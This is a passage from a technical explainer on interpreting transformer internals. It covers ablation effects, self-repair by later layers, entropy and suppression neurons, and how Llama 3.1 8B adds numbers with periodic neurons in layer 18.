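- **Direct effect.** Replace the output, but overwrite every later layer's output and the final normalisation scale with their values from the clean run.
- **Indirect effect.** Keep the output as it was, but give the later layers the outputs they had in the ablated run.

If the output at the last position changes from $y$ to $\tilde{y}$, and each later layer $k$ changes its own output by $\Delta_k$, the logit of token $t$ changes by

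$$\Delta z_t = \underbrace{\frac{u_t \cdot (\tilde{y} - y)}{r}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{r}\sum_k u_t \cdot \Delta_k}_{\text{later layers}} + \text{effect of the change in } r$$

The direct effect needs no extra run, because it depends only on the two outputs, the unembedding and $r$.

The signs differ if the toy model has an earlier MLP layer that writes (3, 1), changing the stream from (−2, 1) to (1, 2). Removing that write changes the last layer's output from (2, −1) to (1.5, 1.5). The table leaves out normalisation.

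| Token | Direct effect of removal | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −3 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Rome | +3 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| the | −1 | +2.5 | +1.5 |

The earlier layer's output directly makes "the" more likely, but the last layer's response to it outweighs this effect, so "the" becomes less likely overall. The claim that the earlier layer promotes "the" is therefore true only of its direct effect.

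An MLP output at an earlier token has no direct effect on the next word, since only attention can carry it to the last position. This applies to the middle-layer MLP outputs that Meng and colleagues located at the last token of the subject's name.

### Later layers compensate for a removal

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and tracked the logit of the model's top token. They expected each replacement to lower this logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because it might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less.

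To find out why, they measured every later layer's direct contribution before and after a removal. When they removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more, and late MLP layers lowered the top token's logit less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP layers' share of the response grew with depth, reaching almost all of it after a removal at layer 23. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the general explanation for compensation.

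Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the total effect of removing a head minus the direct effect. If the removal directly lowers the right token's logit by 0.5 but the total drop is only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

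Part of the repair involves no later layer at all. As in the toy model with normalisation, removing a vector that points the same way as the rest of the stream enlarges the remaining logits. With $r'$ for the new scale and $\text{DE}$ for the head's direct contribution,

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{r}{r'} - 1\right) z + \frac{r}{r'}\,\Delta \text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 12, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the normalisation scale by 2%. The logit changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27, so the 2% change in scale masks almost half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scale shrank in 100% of cases under zero ablation and 91% under resampling. This is another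 reason to avoid zero ablation.

Much of the remaining repair can be traced to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest response made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The responsible neurons change with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest responders on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

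#### Backup or released opposition

A later component could compensate because it switches on when a signal disappears, or because it was already working against that signal. A single ablation can't separate these cases, since it shows only one point of the response. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore changed the signal in steps. They asked four models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations from the values for the given statement ($\lambda = 1$) to those for a matching statement of the opposite kind ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict:

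$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81. It was negative for 52 of those 68, meaning that those 52 supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. The responses were close to straight lines, and lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at values in between well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). A backup that switches on at some threshold would give a bent line. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is an opposing response that is always active, and that ablation only reveals it.

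Their setup also shows that zero ablation can reverse a signal instead of removing it. If a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, the neutral value is 4. Setting the activation to zero on a true statement puts it below the value for false statements, which pushes the model towards "false".

The evidence for a single explanation is narrower than the conclusion drawn from it. It comes mainly from one task and from directions chosen because they write words such as "true" or "wrong". A negative slope can also occur without opposition in the intact model, because a component can help a little at first and more as the signal weakens. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report this pattern in GPT-2 small, on prompts where the model has to choose between two names. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name reduced its lead over the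 other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the joint contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both responses in Pythia-410M, where removing ten heads one after another increased the backups' contribution and reduced the standing suppression almost to zero.

#### Telling compensation from inactivity

When later layers compensate for a component's removal, the component has a large direct effect but a small total effect, whereas a component that does nothing has neither. Removing the component while holding the later layers and $r$ at their clean values is the decisive test, because it reveals the effect that their compensation hid. Holding only some of the later layers fixed shows which ones compensate. When Gong and colleagues held the eight backup heads at their clean outputs, the right name lost a further 0.57 of its lead.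 Detecting redundancy like that among the "an" neurons instead requires removing several neurons together, because the remaining ones may already be sufficient without changing their outputs.

The backup itself is harder to recognise. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, an inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a useless component. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on the amount of damage. They tested attention heads, but the same two ablations could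 be run on MLP layers or neurons.

### Adjacent layers write against each other

Later layers can also oppose earlier outputs when nothing has been removed from the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) summed the attention and MLP outputs of each transformer block and compared these sums between blocks on about 100,000 tokens of text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the summed outputs of neighbouring blocks had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Those of blocks further apart were mostly at right angles or pointed in similar directions. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. It did not appear in Microsoft's Phi models or in GPT-2, which is the source of much of the older evidence in this field.

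A cosine of −0.2 is very unlikely for unrelated vectors with 4,096 coordinates, but it means the second write only modestly corrects the first. If the two writes have equal length, the second cancels 20% of the first, and 96% of the second's squared length comes from its component orthogonal to the first.

The MLP layers appear to carry out the correction. Their outputs oppose those of both the preceding MLP layer and the preceding attention layer, whereas attention outputs tend to resemble one another. This can be true even though Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons in early-middle layers mostly strengthen the directions they detect, because they classified neurons by their weights, not by how often or how strongly each one activates. Most neurons also write in directions unlike their inputs, and many small writes of this kind could together oppose the previous layer's output.

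#### Whether one layer causes the other's response

Two layers could write opposing vectors because both respond to something earlier. Patrawala and colleagues tested this by scaling one block's write between zero and twice its normal size before the next block read it. The opposition grew almost linearly with the scale, so the next block does respond to the write. When they removed the write completely, the next block often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, especially in early layers, so an ablation there would make the next block compensate.

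They then used the Jacobian $J$ of the next block to see which parts of a write it reverses. For a unit vector $q$, the number $q \cdot Jq$ is how much the block writes along $q$ per unit of $q$ added to the stream, for small additions. At −1 the block cancels the addition, and at 0.5 it strengthens it by half. Among the directions that contributed most to each write, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5 when neighbouring blocks opposed each other, and around 0 when they did not. The correction is therefore selective, cancelling some directions and strengthening others. However, these directions accounted for as little as 15% of the write's variance, so the result doesn't describe the whole vector.

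Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer might remove the wrong ones. Corrections were more frequent on tokens whose meaning depends on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had 12.4 corrections on average, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". Patrawala and colleagues did not test their explanation, which would require identifying the removed features and showing that they were wrong for the context. The opposition develops during pretraining, since OLMo 7B had none after 5% of its training and showed it in the middle layers after 21%. It is therefore not a fixed property of the architecture, but it could still be a side effect of how such models train.

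When the next layer cancels part of an MLP output, projecting that output onto the vocabulary can make it look more important than ablation shows it to be. To check for this, a researcher can scale the output up and down and see whether the next layer's write changes in the opposite direction. This test is uninformative when a neuron is nearly silent, because scaling its output changes little downstream. For a particular output direction, the Jacobian gives a first estimate and takes less compute.

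### Neurons that act through normalisation

A neuron can also change the prediction without favouring any token or affecting any later layer. Suppose the toy stream has a third coordinate where all three unembedding rows are zero. Writing to this coordinate then has no direct effect on the logits. Say the final stream is (3, 1, 0) and a last-layer neuron adds (0, 0, 6).

The root mean square of the stream rises from 1.83 to 3.92. The dot products with the unembedding rows haven't changed, so all logits shrink to 47% of their former size:

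| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.64 | 0.77 | 72.9% | 55.1% |
| the | 0.55 | 0.26 | 24.4% | 33.0% |
| Rome | −1.64 | −0.77 | 2.7% | 11.9% |

The ranking stays the same, but the gaps between logits narrow, which makes the prediction less confident. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, goes up.

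Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found what they called an entropy neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model. Its output weight vector had a large norm, but its effect on the logits was the most uniform of any neuron in the model. This was odd because training penalises large weights and a last-layer neuron has no later layer to influence. When they fixed its activation at increasingly high values, the entropy of the model's predictions rose sharply while the correct token's rank hardly changed. Twenty random neurons from the last two layers had much weaker effects. Another neuron, with a nearly opposite output direction, lowered entropy.

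#### Separating the two routes

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests what neurons do on ordinary text, which forcing their activations to high values doesn't show. It replaces activations with their averages over 25,600 tokens of web text and measures the change in prediction loss twice, once normally and once with the normalisation scale frozen at its value in the unmodified model. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random last-layer neurons in GPT-2 small, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

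This is because about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. A long output direction is a less reliable sign of an entropy neuron. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that the entropy neurons of Llama 3 8B have shorter output directions than other neurons.

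One of the six neurons seems to hedge the model's predictions. On ordinary text, it slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also gave GPT-2 small passages of 100 tokens repeated once, which makes the second half easy to predict. Capping the neuron's activation at its first-half average cut the entropy in the second half by up to 70%. Disabling attention heads that detect repetition reduced the neuron's activation, so it responds at least partly to those heads.

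Further support comes from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), which compared versions of GPT-2 medium with and without layer normalisation and concluded that these neurons act through the normalisation's scale. But the neurons don't fully explain a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, even though the models' confidence had changed.

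An entropy neuron is easy to mistake for an inactive one, because its token list is meaningless and removing it rarely changes the top token. Researchers can tell the two apart by removing the neuron and measuring entropy or loss, first with the normalisation scale free to change and then with it frozen. If the neuron is inactive, removing it changes neither measurement.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe neurons that regulate confidence directly, by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One in Pythia-410M moves predictions towards the overall token frequencies, surprisingly by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model would otherwise predict them too often. To test these neurons, they held the logits fixed along the frequency direction, since freezing the normalisation scale isn't the right test here. This removed much of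 the neurons' effect.

### Suppression neurons and switches for attention heads

Gurnee and colleagues came across entropy neurons while looking for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They took five existing versions of GPT-2 medium that differ only in their random starting weights, and correlated the activations of all neurons over 100 million tokens. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model had close counterparts in the others. These universal neurons usually had a recognisable trigger, such as a particular letter, a preceding comma or a medical text. A follow-up paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that ablating universal neurons significantly raised the model's loss.

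Gurnee and colleagues also sorted neurons by their effects on the vocabulary, using the shape of each neuron's scores $u_t \cdot v_i$:

- Prediction neurons strongly raise a small set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and leave most others alone.
- Suppression neurons strongly lower such a set, for example all tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- Partition neurons divide the whole vocabulary, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest.

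Prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the model, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. The pattern was similar in all five versions and in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. This pattern qualifies Geva and colleagues' earlier conclusion that MLP layers work mainly by promotion.

A neuron that suppresses years activates far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it tempers a plausible but uncertain guess, and that several such neurons together give a better estimate than one. Their evidence comes from weights and activations, not an ablation. One could test this by removing the neuron and recording the total probability of all years separately for texts where a year follows and texts where none does. Removal should help in the first case and hurt in the second, so the effects could cancel out in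 the average loss even if the neuron has a real function.

Other neurons affect the prediction by controlling an attention head. A head's attention weights sum to one, and many heads put most of their weight on the first token when there is nothing to copy. That token contributes little to a typical head's output. If a neuron raises the weight on the first token from 20% to 90%, the other tokens' share falls from 80% to 10%, and the head's output shrinks to about an eighth of its previous size.

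Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that suppress attention heads by computing from the weights how much each neuron's output direction would increase a head's attention to the first token. They then took a high-scoring neuron in layer 4 and deleted its output from the input of one layer 5 head, while leaving it in the residual stream for everything else. The head then attended less to the first token and its output grew, so the neuron had been suppressing it. The neuron's token list and direct effect would not show this. Ablating the neuron everywhere might not show it either, if the head has nothing useful to copy in the prompts tested. Deleting the output along a single path and measuring the head itself distinguishes a neuron that suppresses a head from one that does nothing.

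## Working out what a group of neurons computes: addition

Knowing what triggers each neuron and what effect it has doesn't explain how the neurons work together to produce an answer. Addition is one of the few cases where researchers have worked out most of the algorithm. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B (0.2% of the layer's 14,336) that add numbers in prompts such as "6+8=" and in questions such as "What month is six months after August?".

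When asked which month is six months after August, Llama seems to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. It could in principle rotate six places from August instead, because it arranges the twelve months in a circle at the token that names a month.

### Finding the 28 neurons

The search began with the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a matrix $R$ to pick out the few directions of the stream that carry one variable, such as the starting month. The columns of $R$ have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. The test of a candidate $R$ is to run two prompts and copy only that part of the stream from one to the other:

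$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R\,(R^\top h' - R^\top h)$$

Here $h$ is the stream in the prompt being tested and $h'$ is the stream in the other prompt. If $R$ has captured the starting month, the model should answer December, two months after October, when we copy that month from "six months after October" into "two months after April".

The experiment used separately trained matrices for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer, all at the last token. Just before the MLP of layer 18, copying the starting month worked for 93.4% of test pairs, and copying the number to add worked for 97.5%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for copying the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and copying the answer worked for 85.2% of pairs. Weekdays and hours gave similar results. In plain sums, the two inputs were harder to separate (62% and 64%), but copying the answer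 worked for 96.6% of pairs. The MLP of layer 18 therefore turns the two inputs into a result.

Next came the neurons. For each one in the layer, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of its output direction $v_i$ lies in the directions that carry the answer:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\|R^\top v_i\|}{\|v_i\|}$$

With 16 answer directions out of 4,096, a random vector would score about 0.06. The threshold of 0.4 was chosen by eye, and 28 neurons passed it for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons in the three smaller sets are also among the 28 for addition, except one hours neuron. A score of 0.4 means that only 16% of the vector's squared length lies in the answer directions. The method finds only neurons that write the answer at this layer, so it would miss any that prepare the inputs.

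### A sum as a position on several cycles

Each of the 28 neurons' activations rises and falls as the sum grows, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The neurons are grouped by period. To see what each group writes, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts to read the sine and cosine of the sum for each period. Every neuron's output direction lines up best with the probes for its own period, and different groups write in directions at right angles to one another.

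A group with period 10 thus computes only the last digit of the sum. One can picture it as a dial with ten marks, 36 degrees apart. The number 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144 degrees, or mark 4. The sum, 14, is at mark 0 on the dial with 2 marks, mark 4 on the dial with 5, and mark 14 on the dials with 20, 50 and 100.

To see how the six dials single out one answer, suppose for simplicity that they all have the same weight and that each adds to a candidate's logit the cosine of the angle between the candidate's mark and the sum's mark.

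| Candidate | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 13 or 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 4 or 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
| 34 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The long dials rule out 34, which the short dials can't do, but they barely distinguish 14 from 13 because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the dial of 100. The short dials make that distinction. Without the dial of 2, 14's lead over its neighbours would shrink from 2.94 to 0.94. Something similar happens in the model, where two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Zeroing those two moves probability from the right answer to neighbours of the wrong parity.

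All six periods divide 100, so the dials can't tell 14 from 114. This ambiguity, too, shows up in the experiments below.

#### How neurons move the dial

Adding angles requires multiplication. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two inputs on one dial, then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

A gated neuron multiplies two values it reads from the residual stream, so it is well suited to computing such a term. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read one value mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. One neuron with period 5 has a strong gate input when the hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00. Its other input is strong when the number to add is one more than a multiple of five, such as 6 or 11.

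No such neuron computes the sum by itself, because the product $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$ equals half of $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ plus half of $\cos(\alpha-\beta)$. The second term depends on the difference between the inputs, so other neurons have to cancel it. Feucht and colleagues show what the group does on "four hours after 18:00". The neurons of each period write several arrows onto their dial, and for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 the arrows add up to one that points roughly at 22. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 were barely active on this prompt. The group therefore can't distinguish between 2, 22, 42 and 62, so some other part of the model must supply the rough size of the sum.

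### Why August plus six is first 14 and then February

The model seems to answer "six months after August" by first computing an ordinary sum, 6+8=14. The neurons have no dial with twelve marks, which would give February directly. The best evidence for the sum comes from copying the answer part of the residual stream from one task to another at layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues copied it from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February", about as often as it answers month questions correctly unaided. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model output 14.

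The second experiment produced either the expected sum or a number exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, in more than 60% of cases. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra 100 appears because month questions never need a hundreds digit. The experiment never made a month more likely. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15, produced different numbers, which would not happen if the model had already reduced both sums to March.

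The model's mistakes are consistent with this explanation. When asked to add up to 24 months, it was always right if the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time if the answer fell in a later year. If it were adding on a twelve-mark dial, passing December would be no harder than passing June. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying its activations into an addition problem still produced the correct total (here 30) 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

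Feucht and colleagues also used the probes from the addition task to set the dials in a month question to a different sum, and on average the answer shifted to the matching month. They had to write vectors ten times the normal size to get this effect, and it mostly failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". The dials at layer 18 influence the answer, but later layers also use other information.

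### Keeping, zeroing and flipping the neurons

Feucht and colleagues then tested the 28 neurons as a group. They zeroed the layer's other 14,308 neurons, zeroed only the 28, or reversed the sign of the 28 activations. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the first three tasks, it covers additions of up to one full cycle (7 days, 12 months or 24 hours).

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 zeroed | The 28 flipped | Chance |
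|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Zeroing 28 neurons did far more damage than zeroing all the others in the layer, which is a stronger comparison than the usual one with a few random neurons. But all the other layers were working normally, so the second column doesn't mean that the 28 neurons can add on their own. The third column is also well above chance, so the model must have other ways of getting part of the answer.

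Flipping is worse than zeroing because it supplies wrong information instead of none. A reversed arrow points to the opposite side of its dial, which adds 5 to the sum on the dial of 10 and 10 on the dial of 20, so no single number fits all the dials.

The result mostly held when Feucht and colleagues reworded the questions. On "Today is Friday. In three days, what day will it be?" and its variants, the model scored 95.2% when intact, 97.6% with only the 28 neurons and 50.0% without them. Some wordings were too hard for the model to make the test informative. For example, even the intact model named the month of a baby's birth correctly only 18.8% of the time.

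### Heuristics and rotations

Two earlier accounts of how language models add appear to contradict each other. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules held by separate neurons, rather than a real algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models do use an algorithm, which rotates numbers as if on a clock.

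#### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1. For each of the four arithmetic operations, they patched individual neurons and kept the 200 with the largest effects in each of 16 middle and late layers. They then compared the prompts that activate a neuron most with the prompts that satisfy a rule, and assigned the rule to the neuron if at least 60% were the same. The rules include "the result lies between 150 and 180", "the first number is even" and "the result ends in 2". Of the 3,200 neurons, 91% matched at least one rule.

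The 91% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the threshold is low for broad rules. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron with random activations would overlap with that rule by about 50%. Their ablations are better evidence. Zeroing all the neurons assigned to a rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that satisfy the rule, and by less on prompts that don't. They attribute part of the remaining accuracy to the many other rules that apply to the same prompt. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) adopts this account and the same types of rule.

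#### The clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents a number $a$ by its size together with its position on cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix:

$$h_a = C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

The matrix $C$ turns these nine numbers into a stream vector. The fit was tested by inserting the fitted vector for the right number into a prompt containing a wrong number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial fit of similar size.

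In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, attention heads in GPT-J carry both numbers to the last token, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. With all but about 1% of its neurons mean-ablated, GPT-J solved 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance.

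GPT-J's errors are also consistent with this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too high by exactly 10, as one would expect if the short cycles determine the last digit and the long ones are less reliable. An alternative explanation, failing to carry a digit, didn't fit the pattern of errors.

#### One neuron, two descriptions

Many of the same neurons would fit both accounts. The table shows how one might translate between them.

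| A neuron is most active when the sum | As a heuristic | As a wave |
|---|---|---|
| is even | sum divisible by 2 | period 2 |
| ends in 4, and somewhat when it ends in 3 or 5 | last digit is 4 | period 10, with its peak at 4 |
| is around 35, for sums below 100 | sum between 20 and 50 | period 100, with its peak at 35 |

Where a wave fits, it is more informative than a yes-or-no rule because it also predicts the weaker and negative activations. It also implies that the neurons depend on each other, since neurons on a dial have to cancel the unwanted parts of each other's output, whereas a heuristic neuron raises the right answer's score a little whatever the others do.

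The accounts also cover different stages of the computation. The 28 neurons sit in one layer and write a sum, whereas the heuristics come from 16 layers, including late ones that directly promote number tokens. A neuron in layer 24 that responds to results from 150 to 180 may be detecting a sum that earlier layers computed. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that late neurons raise and lower answer tokens periodically, but in patterns too complicated for a simple wave to describe.

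Findings still conflict on whether the neurons form a shared adding step or a collection of separate heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and some of their neurons fit rules about remainders after division by 7 or 13, which cycles of 2, 5 and 10 do not explain. But if the neurons were only independent rules for sums, there would be no reason to expect that one could copy 14 out of a question about August. The evidence favours a shared adding step at layer 18, though the heuristics may still describe the late layers better. Running the rule-matching procedure on the 28 neurons would show how far the two descriptions overlap.

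Kantamneni and Tegmark also found weaker fits for the sum in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and suspected that gated MLPs had led Llama to use a modified algorithm. A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that they fitted only cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, while Feucht and colleagues also found neurons in Llama with periods of 20 and 50.

Another description of addition works digit by digit. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work by Baeumel and colleagues in which models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when one token holds the whole number. This agrees with the dials for at least the units digit, which is exactly what a cycle of 10 represents.

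### Other methods find many of the same neurons

The 28 neurons were chosen using a trained subspace and a threshold set by eye, so it matters whether a different method would pick the same ones. Shilov and colleagues took the 40 neurons in layer 18 with the highest attribution scores from their community search, averaged over 256 prompts per task.

| Task | Neurons selected by Feucht and colleagues | Of these, in the top 40 by attribution |
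|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 (60.7%) |
| Hours | 26 | 20 (76.9%) |
| Months | 16 | 13 (81.3%) |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

Forty neurons drawn at random would include 0.08 of the 28 on average, so the overlap is far greater than chance would produce, although the two teams share three members and used the same prompts. But 23 of the top 40 for addition are not among the 28. Some may be false positives, and others may be addition neurons that the subspace method missed. The community search itself, which did not target arithmetic, found a group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 that is necessary and sufficient on a range of addition prompts.

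Shabalin and Piotrowski studied the layer with transcoders. They selected features that write into the same answer directions, using the same threshold of 0.4, and found 87 in the largest transcoder with two distinct groups of features. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 from the real MLP output cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as zeroing the 28 neurons, which cut it to 23.6%. Because they reused the answer directions, this is a check on the neurons' role, not an independent discovery.

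Of the 87 features, 63 closely match single neurons. With only those 63 removed, accuracy was 75.2%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski take the 24 to be artifacts of incomplete training. This is hard to reconcile with their results, because removing both groups did far more damage than the two separate removals would suggest. The 24 features may instead have outputs that overlap with those of the 63, so that either group can partly compensate for the loss of the other, as the neurons active after "an" do.

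### What remains unexplained

Nobody has traced how layers after 18 turn the sum, 14, into February. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably detect a circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25, so the conversion probably happens between layer 18 and those layers. The model makes many of its mistakes at this step. Nobody has traced the earlier step either, in which "August" comes to act as an 8.

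**The exact multiplication.** Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use the identity for $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ but could not isolate it in GPT-J. In Llama, some neurons take one reading from each input, which suggests that the model uses the identity, but they do so only in questions about hours, months and weekdays. In plain sums, all 28 neurons respond to both inputs through both readings, and it is less clear how the products then combine.

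**The size of the sum.** Keeping only the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 94.6% to 86.4%, mostly on problems where both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues infer that they missed some neurons with long periods. The model must also distinguish 14 from 114. The size term in the helix could do this. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that many late neurons in GPT-J write with a period of 200, which would separate the two numbers.

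Copying from a weekday question into a sum gave results that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0. These results may be compatible, because if Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, which has the same position as 0 on the dials of 2, 5 and 10. Neither result explains why Monday would be 5, and Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand it.

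The 28 neurons belong to one model, and Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that count forward, not ones such as "four months before July". Llama represents a number of up to three digits as a single token. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into separate digits, so it needs extra steps to combine them before it can start adding.
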